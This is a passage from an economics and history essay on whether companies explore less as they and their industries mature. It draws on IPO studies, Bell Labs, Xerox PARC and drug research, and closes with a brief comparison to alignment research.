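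The latest version of the argument, *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025), is more mixed. It concludes that specialisation may have helped some sectors but seems to have left a gap in others.

### What happens when a company goes public

Shareholders might also discourage exploration, but this is hard to test. Companies often go public soon after a breakthrough, and their next inventions will probably be less impressive whoever owns them. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this return to normal would look like an effect of going public.

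Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that went public with companies at a similar stage that filed to do so and then withdrew. A company might withdraw because its research was going badly, so he used movements of the Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, in the two months after each filing.

Suppose two similar companies file to go public in the same year, and the Nasdaq falls sharply after the first files but rises after the second. The first is more likely to withdraw, for reasons that have little to do with its research. If companies that file before a fall produce better inventions over the next five years than companies that file before a rise, the most likely explanation is that more of them stayed private. Bernstein also checked two-month periods in which the companies' ownership was already fixed. Nasdaq movements in those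 periods had no effect on later innovation, which makes it less likely that the index was affecting research in some other way.

Bernstein measured the quality of a patent by how often later patents cited it, compared with other patents from the same year and field. Going public reduced this measure by about 40%, while the number of patents did not change. He interprets this as a move towards more conventional projects. Andrews (2013), summarising an earlier version of the study for Stanford's business school, reports that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave if their company went public, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies hired new inventors, which made up for part of the loss.

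In the five years after listing, the companies also got almost a third of their patents from businesses they had acquired, and these patents were better than the ones they produced themselves. A listed company may therefore explore less in its own laboratories but still reward exploration elsewhere, as in the division of labour that Arora and colleagues describe.

The reasons for the fall in quality are less certain. In Bernstein's 2011 draft, the fall was smaller at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from shareholders. This suggests that managers who worry about shareholders choose safer projects. But he could not rule out that inventors lose motivation once they are rich and own less of whatever they invent next. Companies with plenty of money may also turn to selling what they have already invented.

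The method is also limited because it measures the effect only on companies whose plans to list depended on market conditions. Almost a third of the withdrawals happened in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. A company that could sell its shares in nearly any market, as Anthropic perhaps could now that it has filed for a listing, might respond differently to listing.

### Is age to blame?

Bernstein's companies were at similar stages when they filed, so age cannot easily explain why their research diverged. A steady effect of ageing also cannot explain why the number of papers published by IBM's scientists rose and then fell. They published 594 papers in 1981, when the company was about 70 years old, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006.

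*Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Choi, Braguinsky and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite trend among the largest American firms. It counted "novel" patents, which combined two kinds of technology for the first time, such as a 2006 Nike patent that joined wireless transmitters to shoes and clothing. The largest firms' share of these patents fell from 1980 until about 2000, then recovered, and by the mid-2010s was higher than at any time since 1980.

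At about the same time, the largest firms' teams of inventors also came to cover a wider range of technologies, relative to those of other firms. From the late 1990s, the largest firms began to regain the advantage in cash holdings that they had been losing. When a firm's cash increased, its novel patents rose more than twice as much as its patents overall. This looks like evidence that exploration is supported by slack, which is organisation theorists' term for money, time or equipment that an organisation does not have to commit to its immediate goals. The wider range of expertise fits the earlier finding that companies did less science as they narrowed.

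The recovery shows that large size and market leadership are compatible with more novelty. Choi and colleagues also found that individual firms produced more novel patents as they joined the largest group, especially after the early 2000s. But the recovery does not show that old firms became adventurous again, because a young firm can also become one of the largest.

The effect of competition is less clear. The results in *Firm R&D Behavior and Evolving Technology in Established Industries* are most consistent with firms investing in research mainly to regain a lost advantage. A threatened firm may therefore do more research, but if its aim is to catch up, it can often do so by improving on what its rivals already sell.

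Of the possible causes, a stock-market listing has the strongest evidence, because Bernstein's study was close to an experiment. The evidence for cash, narrower firms and competition is correlational, and none of these studies isolates an effect of age itself.

### What patents and papers miss

Patent counts can change even when inventiveness does not. Griliches (1989) pointed out that a fall in patents granted may mean only that budget problems or inefficiency at the government patent office have put examiners behind with their work. Agarwal (1998) lists other common complaints, including that a simple count gives a trivial patent as much weight as an important one. The patent office also classifies inventions by what they do, which makes it hard to assign them to the industries that use them.

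Citations help separate important patents from trivial ones, but they measure success, and exploratory research often fails. Choi and colleagues found that 42% of novel patents led to no further patents using the same combination within five years. A company that tried ten strange ideas that all failed would look unadventurous on a citation-based measure. Part of the 40% fall that Bernstein found could therefore come from worse luck or weaker inventors rather than fewer attempts at something new. Failures that a company neither patents nor publishes do not appear in any of these studies.

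Companies can also change their patent and paper counts by changing what they reward. In 1989 IBM began requiring its scientists to earn between 25% and 50% of their performance points through patents. Patenting increased greatly, and the scientists wrote far fewer technical disclosures (short reports of minor findings). Around the same time, IBM told its research units to become more commercial. Its patents and papers alone are not enough to determine how much of the later change was in the research itself rather than in how scientists reported it.

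## Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

The histories of Bell Labs and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) do not show that the age of an industry was to blame for the laboratories' troubles, though people who argue that mature companies give up exploration often cite them. Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, and its scientists invented the transistor. PARC belonged to a copier maker, and its researchers built much of what became the personal computer. The histories do support parts of the usual account, in which both laboratories did wonderful things while their owners were rich and patient, and suffered once business pressures took over.

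### How a telephone monopoly paid for research

AT&T owned nearly every stage of the telephone business. Bell Labs, founded in 1925, did the research; Western Electric, a subsidiary, made the equipment; and local operating companies bought it and connected the calls. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones.

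After a 1934 law, AT&T was also subject to rate-of-return regulation, in which a regulator sets prices that cover a company's costs and give it a fair return on its capital. Suppose a telephone company has $10 billion of capital, a permitted return of 7%, and costs of $3 billion, including $100 million for research. It may collect $3.7 billion from its customers. If it halves its research spending, its costs and the amount it may collect both fall by $50 million, so its profit stays at $700 million. Real regulators adjust prices more slowly and can refuse to count some costs, but AT&T still had much less to gain from cutting research than an ordinary company.

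The Bell System, as AT&T and its subsidiaries were known, spent a steady 2% to 3% of its revenue on research and development between 1966 and 1982. The telephone business kept growing, so Bell Labs grew too, from 6,000 staff in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965 and about 25,000 in the early 1980s.

Few Bell Labs employees did exploratory research. When Nelson (1962) studied the lab in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, it had about 11,000 employees, a third of them scientists and engineers. About 85% of the scientists and engineers were developing particular devices and systems for the telephone network or the armed forces. The rest, about 500 people or less than 5% of the total staff, worked in research, much of it with no specific practical aim.

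Good Science Project's *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right* explains that basic researchers at Bell Labs, unlike most of their colleagues, had no assigned projects. But managers taught them to look for problems whose answers were likely to help the telephone business.

Bell Labs studied a wide range of subjects because nobody knew in 1925 which parts of science would matter for telephones. The first head of research wanted his department to cover metallurgy, optics, mathematics, and even physiology and meteorology. Because its system was so large, AT&T could hope that a discovery in any of these fields would be useful somewhere, but often it was not. In 1934 government investigators reported that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents and used fewer than half of them.

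### The transistor and information theory

In the 1940s, telephone equipment and radios relied on vacuum tubes, which were bulky and used a lot of power, to amplify weak electrical signals. William Shockley, a physicist at Bell Labs, believed he could make an amplifier out of a semiconductor, a material that conducts electricity less well than a metal. In the summer of 1945 he persuaded Mervin Kelly, the director of research, and others to form a new group of physicists, chemists and metallurgists to study solids. The group cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked with Shockley on semiconductors.

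As Nelson tells it, the invention came out of a failure:

1. Shockley calculated that an electric field applied from outside a semiconductor would change the number of electrons free to carry current inside it. In tests, the effect was about a thousandth of what he had predicted, and sometimes in the wrong direction.
2. His colleague John Bardeen suggested that the surface of the material was trapping the electrons.
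3. Bardeen and Walter Brattain did a series of experiments to test this idea. In one of them they placed two electrical contacts close together on a crystal of germanium, and found that a current through one contact increased the current through the other. They had made an amplifier, but it did not work in the way that anyone had planned.
4. Explaining this result drew attention to a kind of current that researchers had been neglecting. Shockley used it to design a different and mostly better device, the junction transistor, which the group could make reliably by 1951.

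The group never listed the possible approaches and chose the most promising one, because the approach that finally worked was not clear to anyone until late in the project. Nelson's later doubts about treating research as a gamble with known odds fit this history well.

The group's research still had a practical purpose. Bell's managers thought that semiconductor research would probably improve several devices the company already used, even if nobody managed to build an amplifier. They were also prepared to pay for development, and by about 1960 the Labs had spent more on making transistors reliable and cheap to produce than on the research that led to them.

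Information theory was further from any product. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at the Labs, published it in 1948. It gives a mathematical measure of information and sets limits on how much a noisy line can carry, and it later helped make digital networks possible. Gertner (2026), in *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation*, points out that nothing forced AT&T to employ mathematicians like Shannon, and that telephone companies in other countries did not do this kind of work.

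### The 1956 settlement

In 1949 the American government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. It accused AT&T of shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment, partly by refusing to license its patents. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the breakup, and the two sides settled in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

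The settlement freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. About 58% of them were mainly useful outside telecommunications. Watzinger and his co-authors used the settlement to test whether the patents had held back other inventors. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with about 70,000 others of the same age, in the same technical class and with the same number of early citations. If free licences helped other inventors, later patents should have cited the Bell patents more often.

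Citations to the two groups followed almost the same path until 1954. From 1955, when the terms of the deal were becoming known, until 1960, other companies and inventors cited each Bell patent about 0.135 times a year, 17% more than the expected 0.115. The increase faded as the patents expired.

Small newcomers accounted for most of the rise. Inventors and companies that held few patents and had started patenting less than ten years earlier cited Bell's technology 32% more, compared with about 6% more for everyone else. Four large companies that already had access to Bell's patents did not cite them more often after the settlement, so it is unlikely that Bell's technologies just happened to become fashionable in 1955.

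In telecommunications itself, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase. Anyone could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone, but AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The patents were therefore of little use to other manufacturers, who could not reach customers.

The settlement also narrowed Bell Labs' research. The laboratory kept growing, but a larger share of its patents were in telecommunications, the only business its owner could now enter. The cause was a legal restriction, and the industry's maturity had hardly changed.

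### A great laboratory in a mature industry

The telephone industry of the 1950s looks very mature. One company made more than 90% of the equipment, and newcomers found it almost impossible to sell to its network. Bell Labs still did exploratory research in those years, so maturity alone does not put an end to exploration.

AT&T could wait for results partly because it had no rivals to undercut, so it escaped the price competition in Utterback's and Klepper's theories. Bell Labs engineers first outlined a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s, and their successors began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s, a wait of about 30 years that few companies with competitors would have accepted.

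Another reason is that the industry had settled at one level while much remained open at others, as Murmann and Frenken's idea of layers allows. Customers knew what a telephone was, but engineers still had to work out how to send a call under the Atlantic, and then how to send a million a day. Arno Penzias, who won a Nobel Prize for work at the Labs, told Gertner that it was a "problem-rich environment". Electronics was also a young science, and wartime research on radar had just greatly improved the materials that the transistor group used.

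The history of Bell Labs supports both Schumpeter's view that secure profits can pay for exploration and Arrow's view that a monopolist has little reason to replace what it already sells. In 1934 Clarence Hickman, a Bell engineer, developed an answering machine, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared that people would make fewer calls if they thought someone might record their conversations.

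### After the break-up

In 1974 the government sued AT&T again. In 1982 the company agreed to give up its local operating companies, which became seven independent businesses on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept Bell Labs, Western Electric and the long-distance network. Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* (2024) gives the popular account that funding then dried up, and the discoveries with it.

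At first, however, funding rose. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, quote a 1989 magazine report that AT&T had raised its research and development budget from about $2 billion a year at the break-up to $2.7 billion in 1988, well ahead of inflation. About 10% of the Labs' budget still went to basic research.

They also estimated how the break-up affected patenting by comparing AT&T and the other successors of the Bell System with a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose combined patenting had followed Bell's closely until 1981. The successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this mix, a drop of 24%. But by a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by later citations. These estimates for a single company are fragile, since something unusual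 at IBM or Kodak in the 1980s could distort them.

The evidence for the whole field is stronger. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison would predict, and companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase. Each field also had patents in about 7% more of its technical subcategories, which suggests inventors were trying a wider range of approaches. The monopoly held by Bell Labs' owner may have made the field as a whole less varied, even if the lab itself was the best place in the world for exploratory research.

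Patents are a poor measure of research that isn't aimed at a product, though. Work done at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990 later won four Nobel Prizes, but the people and equipment behind some of it were probably in place before 1984.

Undirected research changed more gradually. According to MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs*, from the early 1990s about half the researchers worked on joint projects with the company's business units, with milestones and timetables. In 1996 the Labs passed to Lucent, a new equipment company. Some researchers left, although Physics Today's *Bell Labs Research Regroups as Parent Lucent Shrinks* reports that the physical sciences later recovered. Lucent's business slumped in 2001. Agere, a components business it was spinning off, laid off about a third of its workforce, including many former Bell Labs scientists.

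In Physics Today's *The Bell Tolls for Bell Labs*, Dick Slusher, who spent 41 years at the Labs, said the rule for his first 30 years was "Do good physics". He said managers later wanted scientists to see whether they could help the company, and finally wanted them to choose work that could attract outside funding.

The vice-president of research replied that about 20% of the staff of 850 still did undirected research. That would be about 170 people, down from about 500 in research when Nelson visited, even though the quoted share was higher. The two shares are not really comparable, because Nelson's total included thousands of development engineers, whom the later figure probably leaves out.

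### Why Xerox founded PARC

Xerox was large and prosperous when it set up PARC in 1970. It began this exploratory research because it expected the copier industry to mature. In *Personal distributed computing* (1988), Butler Lampson, who helped design PARC's best-known computer, writes that Xerox expected copiers to stop being a high-growth business by the 1980s and wanted the technical basis for electronic office products that could take their place.

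Xerox PARC was small, with only about 350 staff even in 1985, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), which draws on interviews with people who had worked there. Xerox's chairman had said that the company would develop "the architecture of information", but neither he nor his speechwriter knew exactly what this meant. The physicist George Pake ran the centre and hired Robert Taylor, who had funded much of America's best computer research while at the Defense Department and knew whom to recruit.

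Researchers, not managers, started projects and tried to persuade colleagues to help. The support a project got depended on how many people joined. The founders also agreed that anything they built had to work for 100 users, which gave them a practical test of ideas that had no market yet.

The Alto shows how quickly this could work. In September 1972 Lampson and Chuck Thacker asked Alan Kay, who worked in another part of PARC, whether he had any money. He had about $250,000 set aside for other machines, and they offered to build him a computer instead. The first Alto, a personal computer with a screen that could show graphics, was running by April 1973. About 200 were in daily use by the end of 1976, when the first hobbyist kits were just appearing. Kay had slack in his budget, which he could redirect in one conversation without asking headquarters to approve a plan.

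### What Xerox used and what it let go

The laser printer nearly failed to reach the market. Gary Starkweather had the idea at Xerox's older laboratory in New York state, but his manager thought nobody there would listen to him, so Starkweather moved to PARC. In 1972 a government laboratory invited bids for five laser printers. Xerox declined, because it might have lost $150,000 if the machines needed as many repairs as copiers did. Two years later a committee was about to choose a rival technology when Jack Goldman, Xerox's head of research, flew two vice-presidents to California overnight to see the printer working. Xerox put it on sale in 1977, and the profits more than repaid everything the company had spent on PARC in its first ten years.

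Xerox had less success with most of the other inventions that former staff described to IEEE Spectrum.

| Work at PARC | What Xerox did with it | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Alto computer and overlapping windows | Used Altos widely in its own offices, but gained little from them commercially | Apple used many of the ideas in the Lisa and the Macintosh |
| Ethernet, which links computers in a building | Used it to connect its own machines | Robert Metcalfe, one of its inventors, founded the network company 3Com |
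| Superpaint, for making pictures on a computer | Left one researcher to pursue it | He left in 1979 to sell a paint system of his own |
| Touch tablet for drawing | Did not file for a patent, and let its inventor take it | He sold it for home computers at under $100 |

Xerox came to manage how technology left its research centres. Chesbrough's *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities* follows 35 organisations that grew out of those centres between 1979 and 1998. Xerox at first let people leave as they pleased, then made arrangements case by case, and later set up an internal venture capital fund. Eventually it kept only the projects that fitted its strategy. It used spin-offs to leave fields it considered marginal, and so gave up much of the research's potential value. Some of the new companies found outside investors and did well.

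So a project can survive after its parent company loses interest. But Chesbrough counted only projects that became organisations, so he left out the ideas that nobody took up. A successful spin-off also does not prove that Xerox would have succeeded with the same technology. Chesbrough argues in *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* that such companies need room to experiment and adapt, which a parent trying to coordinate its businesses may not allow.

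Spin-offs are also better at selling existing ideas than at finding new ones. Richard Shoup, who built Superpaint, admitted that his company's first product had no technological leaps and was just a commercial version of what he had made at PARC. Investors will often fund that kind of work, but they have less reason to fund research with nothing to sell, such as most theoretical work on alignment.

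### Did maturity kill these laboratories?

The dates at Bell Labs and Xerox PARC do not fit the idea that exploratory research declines as an industry matures. Bell Labs did its most famous work while the telephone industry was closed to newcomers, and it declined after the industry opened up. Between 1982 and 1987, the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403. Xerox started PARC because it expected growth in copiers to slow, and PARC was still operating in 2002, when it became a separate company.

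The loss of monopoly profits explains more, at least for Bell Labs. In 1982 the Bell System bought 92% of its equipment from Western Electric, but by 1986 the share had dropped to 58%. AT&T could no longer count on selling whatever its laboratory developed, or on keeping the benefits. Yet the research budget grew for several years after the break-up, so competition did not cause immediate cuts. More likely, it made the laboratory depend on its owner's success in the market, with no monopoly to protect the scientists when Lucent ran into trouble.

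Bell Labs also benefited from its managers. During the Depression, when few employers had money, Kelly travelled around the country hiring brilliant young scientists, including Shockley. John Mayo, a later president of the Labs, told Gertner that we can only speculate about why Kelly's generation invested so heavily in "the unknown". But the laboratory did not depend on Kelly alone. He was no longer president when Nelson published his study in 1962, and the Labs produced the Unix operating system seven years later.

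It is also hard to separate the effect of patient managers from that of secure funding. In *Inside Bell Labs*, Begley describes a shareholder who wanted to know why AT&T was paying a scientist to study ants in Brazil instead of paying higher dividends. A manager can answer that question more easily if a regulator has largely fixed the company's profits.

Finally, researchers had better opportunities elsewhere. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* says that Bell Labs had no equal until Silicon Valley rose to prominence in the 1960s. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought this competition arose partly from Bell's generous licensing and the departure of people like Shockley, who left to start a semiconductor company in California. PARC later had the same problem. By 1985, Kay and several colleagues were at Apple, and others had founded companies. A laboratory can lose its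 lead this way without becoming less adventurous, but these departures do not explain why the physicists who stayed at Bell Labs had to look for outside funding.

The best-supported explanation for Bell Labs' decline is the loss of its protected income, although the effect took many years to appear. At PARC, the main failure came after the exploratory research, when Xerox had to decide what to do with the results.

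### Why famous laboratories can mislead

We remember Bell Labs and Xerox PARC because they succeeded. Suppose 100 companies give their scientists complete freedom, and five of them produce something as important as the transistor. Historians will write about the five and notice that all five gave their scientists freedom. To find out whether freedom helped, we would also need to study the other 95, and companies that closely controlled their scientists' work.

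Most mature companies never had anything like Bell Labs, which in 1950 employed about 1% of America's scientists and engineers, so its fall is weak evidence of what usually happens to research in an ageing company. The general decline in corporate publishing since 1980 is better evidence. Even in Bell Labs' best years, Nelson (1959) observed that many of the most significant inventions still came from small workshops, and that radio and the jet engine often needed new firms because established ones could not see how to profit from them.

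People can also use famous cases to support almost any lesson, citing the transistor in favor of monopolies or the answering machine against them. Comparisons help rule some lessons out. Telephone companies in many other countries were also monopolies with captive customers, but they did not fund work like Shannon's. Secure profits may have been necessary for Bell Labs, but they were not enough on their own to produce a lab like it.

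## Drug research

Drug companies leave better records of their failures than Bell Labs or Xerox did. They patent most molecules before serious development starts, and they must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people in the United States. Researchers can therefore count failed projects as well as successful ones. The industry is also old, expensive and dependent on science, so if maturity makes companies imitate, we should be able to see it here.

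### A hundredfold fall in productivity

In 1950, a billion dollars of research led to about 100 times as many new drugs as it did in 2010, after adjusting for inflation. In 2012 Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, and three co-authors named this decline Eroom's law. ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards. Moore's law describes how quickly computer chips improved over the same decades.) According to Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year stayed between 20 and 30 until about 2010, while companies spent more and more on each one.

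The 2012 paper proposed four causes:

1. Old drugs stay on the market. A new drug has to improve on all the earlier ones, including those that have lost their patents and now cost very little. The paper called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because few people would buy new songs if they had to beat the Beatles and the old records were free.
2. Regulators become more cautious. They ask for more evidence after each safety scandal and rarely relax the rules afterwards.
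3. Companies throw money at the problem. While research was paying well, managers added staff and projects in the hope of beating their rivals, and costs rose.
4. Companies put too much faith in basic biology and brute force. They began to screen huge numbers of molecules against a single biological target, although older methods, such as trying chemicals on animals, may have been better at finding useful drugs.

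In his later essay, Scannell argues that the first cause is probably the most important. When a laboratory test predicts well which drugs will help patients, companies use it to find good drugs. When the patents on those drugs expire, their prices drop, often to about a tenth of what they were. (About a third of American prescriptions were for such generic drugs in 1994, compared with more than 90% now.) Companies then have little to gain from further research on that disease, so they stop using the test and move on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the laboratory tests are poor.

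Poor tests are costly because companies go on to try useless drugs on people. Suppose one candidate in 100 would work, and two laboratory tests each pass 80% of those. The better test also passes 5% of the useless candidates, and the poorer test passes 20%. One company uses the poorer test and makes up for it by screening ten times as many candidates.

| | Better test | Poorer test |
|---|---:|---:|
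| Candidates screened | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Working drugs that pass | 80 | 800 |
| Useless drugs that pass | 495 | 19,800 |
| Drugs to try on people for each one that works | about 7 | about 26 |

The second company finds more drugs, but has to test almost four times as many in people for each success. This may be why productivity fell even though screening and DNA sequencing became far cheaper.

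The industry's past successes are a kind of maturity, but here they have the opposite effect from the one the usual life-cycle theory predicts. Cheap old drugs push companies to move from problems they know how to solve to unfamiliar ones.

The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA's main drug centre approved 46 new drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Half of the 46 were for rare diseases, and Scannell notes that the average new drug now has fewer potential patients.

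Drug research productivity has stabilised but not recovered, and costs have kept rising. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. It estimates that research earned a return of 7.0% in 2025, but only 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the new weight-loss treatments. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which examined the 200 largest companies, puts the cost at more than $3.5 billion per new drug.

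Not everyone thinks rising costs are a sign of trouble. *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity* (Pauly and Myers, 2016) found that the industry had responded consistently to demand since the late 1980s and that the extra spending seemed to have been profitable. If people will pay more for treatments, it makes sense for companies to pursue more difficult ones. But Scannell's figures show that the industry's return on shareholders' capital has fallen since about 2000 and is now roughly the same as in other industries.

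### How to measure a drug's novelty

Drug companies can become less productive without imitating more. Productivity measures how many drugs they get for their money, not how novel those drugs are. A company could even raise its productivity by making low-risk copies of existing drugs.

*Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, by Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, measures a drug's novelty by comparing its chemical structure with those of earlier drugs. The similarity score for two molecules is the number of chemical fragments they share divided by the number of different fragments in the two combined. If one molecule has 50 fragments, another has 60 and they share 40, there are 70 different fragments and the score is 40/70, or 0.57. The paper compares each new drug candidate with every earlier one that had reached human trials and keeps the highest score. A low score means that the drug is novel.

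Mevacor, approved in 1987 as the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, scored 0.25. Pravachol, the second, scored 0.61. Zocor, which followed two months later, scored 0.82 because it was so similar to Mevacor.

This measure has a big advantage over counting citations, because a strange drug that fails still counts as novel. But it can mislead, as with Crestor and Lipitor, which have quite different structures but are often prescribed interchangeably by doctors. It also does not work for biologics, which are made from proteins, cells or other biological material and account for about 20% of drug development.

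Novel drugs were riskier. About 18% of all candidates won approval, but the chance was 4.4 percentage points lower for a candidate one standard deviation more novel. A company with 100 of these more novel candidates could expect 13 or 14 approvals instead of 18. It would look less productive, although investors valued the patents on more novel drugs about 10% more highly. A fall in approvals per dollar could therefore be a sign of more exploration.

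In this case, however, exploration seems to have fallen in both share and amount. In a 2019 draft of the same study, Krieger and colleagues reported that the share of candidates with scores above 0.9, which are nearly copies, doubled between 1999 and 2014. An earlier version, *Developing Novel Drugs* (Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, 2017), reported that the number of novel candidates also fell.

Average novelty fell even when the researchers compared each candidate only with those that had entered human trials in the previous five years. They made this comparison because a drug from 2014 has more predecessors to resemble than a drug from 1999, which could account for some of the apparent decline. The missing biologics are a more serious problem. If the most adventurous teams switched to biologics, the remaining research would look more and more imitative even if the industry was exploring as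 much as ever.

### What companies did with a windfall

Krieger and colleagues found that drug candidates at established companies were more often novel, the opposite of what we would expect if age made companies imitate. They called a candidate novel if it was more unusual than the median. By this standard, 56% of the candidates at companies with more than 20 approved drugs were novel, compared with 47% at companies with none. The relationship was even stronger among drugs that companies had developed themselves, so the established companies were not simply buying novel drugs from others.

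The researchers used a change in American law to test whether money was the reason. In 2003 Congress voted to extend Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to cover the drugs they take at home. Companies that already sold such drugs could expect a windfall. But they might also develop more drugs because older people would now buy more of them, whether or not the companies had spare money.

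The researchers therefore compared companies that had the same opportunities but different windfalls. Suppose two companies each sell one drug mainly to older people and another mainly to younger people. The first company's patent on the drug for older people will last for years, but its other patent is about to expire. The second company is in the opposite position. Both have the same reason to develop new drugs for older people, but the first will make much more from the new law.

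An increase of one standard deviation in the size of the windfall led companies to start developing about 11% more drugs. Nearly all the extra drugs were relatively novel, and the number of near-copies did not clearly rise. Companies also developed more drugs for children, who gained nothing from the law, so higher demand probably doesn't explain the increase.

The increase began in 2004, two years before the new insurance fully took effect. Of the drugs that entered development in 2004, 86% had at least one patent application from before the law. So the companies already had the ideas, and started to use them once they expected to have more money. Krieger and colleagues think the companies had held back because they feared running short of money if a risky drug failed, even if they had enough at the time.

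This is better evidence that slack matters than the link Choi and colleagues found between cash and novel patents, because the law gave some companies more money for reasons unrelated to their research. Youth can't explain why companies with larger windfalls became more adventurous after the law passed.

More slack does not always help, though. Companies that had been short of cash responded strongly to the windfall, while those with plenty showed no significant response, although the difference between the two groups was not always statistically significant. Slack also cannot explain the whole trend, since near-copies became more common over a period when many companies received this windfall. Good new molecules may also have become harder to find.

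Another result fits Arrow's argument about secure profits. Other things being equal, companies with more years left on their patents started developing fewer new drugs after 2003. Companies about to lose their patents had more reason to look for replacements.

### Buying a project to stop it

A company that does not want to replace its own product may also want to stop others from replacing it. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) tested whether drug companies buy competing projects to shut them down. An earlier version of the study followed more than 35,000 drug projects to see which ones continued.

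Buyers seldom admit to dropping a project to protect their own products, so Cunningham and colleagues compared acquired drug projects that overlapped with something the buyer already had to projects that did not. If buyers were choosing projects only on their merits, they should have continued both kinds at about the same rate. The rate was 23.4% lower for the overlapping projects.

The gap was concentrated where the buyer faced little competition or its own patent still had many years to run. A wish to protect existing profits would explain this pattern, while poorer quality in the overlapping projects would not. Cunningham and colleagues also found that an unusual number of these deals were just small enough to avoid scrutiny by competition authorities.

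They estimated that between 5.3% and 7.4% of acquisitions in the industry were killer acquisitions. A gap of 23.4% can lead to a figure of this size. If a quarter of acquired projects overlap with the buyer's, and the buyer kills 23.4% of those, it kills about 6% of all the projects it acquires. Smith School of Business' *Killer Acquisitions* reports that without such deals, companies would have about 5% more drugs in development each year.

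More than nine in ten acquisitions therefore had some other purpose. The projects that were shut down were also, by definition, similar to something the buyer already had, so killer acquisitions probably reduce competition more than they reduce exploration. Because the founders still get paid, these acquisitions may even encourage people to start companies, though mostly ones that threaten an existing product.

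### Where new drugs come from

Much of the exploration in drug research happens outside the large companies, through the division of labour that Arora and colleagues describe. Investors typically pay for a small biotechnology company's first trials. If the results are good, a large company buys the drug or the whole business and runs the biggest trials.

In 2010 Robert Kneller published a study that traced the inventors of 252 drugs the FDA approved between 1998 and 2007. Established drug companies had discovered 58% of them. The other 42% came from universities (24%) and biotechnology companies (18%). About two-thirds of the university discoveries went to biotechnology companies for development, and the rest went to established drug companies.

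Publicly funded researchers contribute to many more drugs than they discover. In 2018 Ekaterina Cleary and colleagues found that the National Institutes of Health, America's main public funder of medical research, had funded published work related to all 210 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2016. Most of that work was about the drugs' biological targets rather than the drugs themselves.

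Small companies now also bring many drugs to market. Biotechnology and specialty drug companies accounted for six of the seven new drugs that the FDA approved in December 2025, according to BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026). This covers only one month, and the company that sells a drug may not have discovered it. AZoLifeSciences' *2025 Innovation Crisis for Big Pharmaceutical* describes how Pfizer, Johnson & Johnson and AbbVie have repeatedly bought products that other companies first developed.

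Large drug companies also pay for some early exploration outside their own labs. AbbVie used profits from Humira, for several years the world's best-selling drug, to put more than $200 million into a partnership with the biotechnology company Alector on Alzheimer's disease. It spent another $250 million on a deal with Google's Calico to work on cancer and brain diseases. A count of AbbVie's internal projects could leave out both deals.

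Krieger and colleagues found more novelty in large companies' own research than in small companies' research, so exploration is not limited to small companies. But a researcher whose employer rejects an unusual drug can take it elsewhere.

### What the division of labour needs

This arrangement depends partly on patents. A patent on a molecule largely solves Arrow's problem of how to sell information. In the data Krieger and colleagues used, 94% of drugs had a patent application by the time they entered laboratory and animal testing, so a small company could show its results to a buyer without giving the drug away.

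However, patents do not protect everything a company learns. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2023) found that novel drug candidates generate more knowledge for others to use than incremental ones do. Companies that pursue novel drugs therefore do a lot of work that others benefit from without paying, even though the industry has unusually strong patents.

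Small companies also need buyers, preferably several. If the only possible buyer already sells a competing drug, it may want to shut the project down. Having many buyers makes this less likely and lets investors pay for early research without building a global sales force.

Finally, everyone has to agree on what counts as success. Scientists may argue for years about how a drug works, but a good clinical trial can settle whether it helps patients. Investors can also use the results of each stage of testing to decide whether to continue. Krieger and colleagues found no significant difference in the chance of approval between novel and familiar drugs that had reached the last stage of human trials. A large company can therefore wait to buy a novel drug until somebody else has taken most of the extra risk.

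Alignment research is weaker on all three counts. A company can patent some technical methods, but not a theorem about how agents behave. It would also struggle to prove that a rival was using its training method, since the training happens inside the rival's data centres. And many alignment researchers would not want to stop others from using a method that made AI safer.

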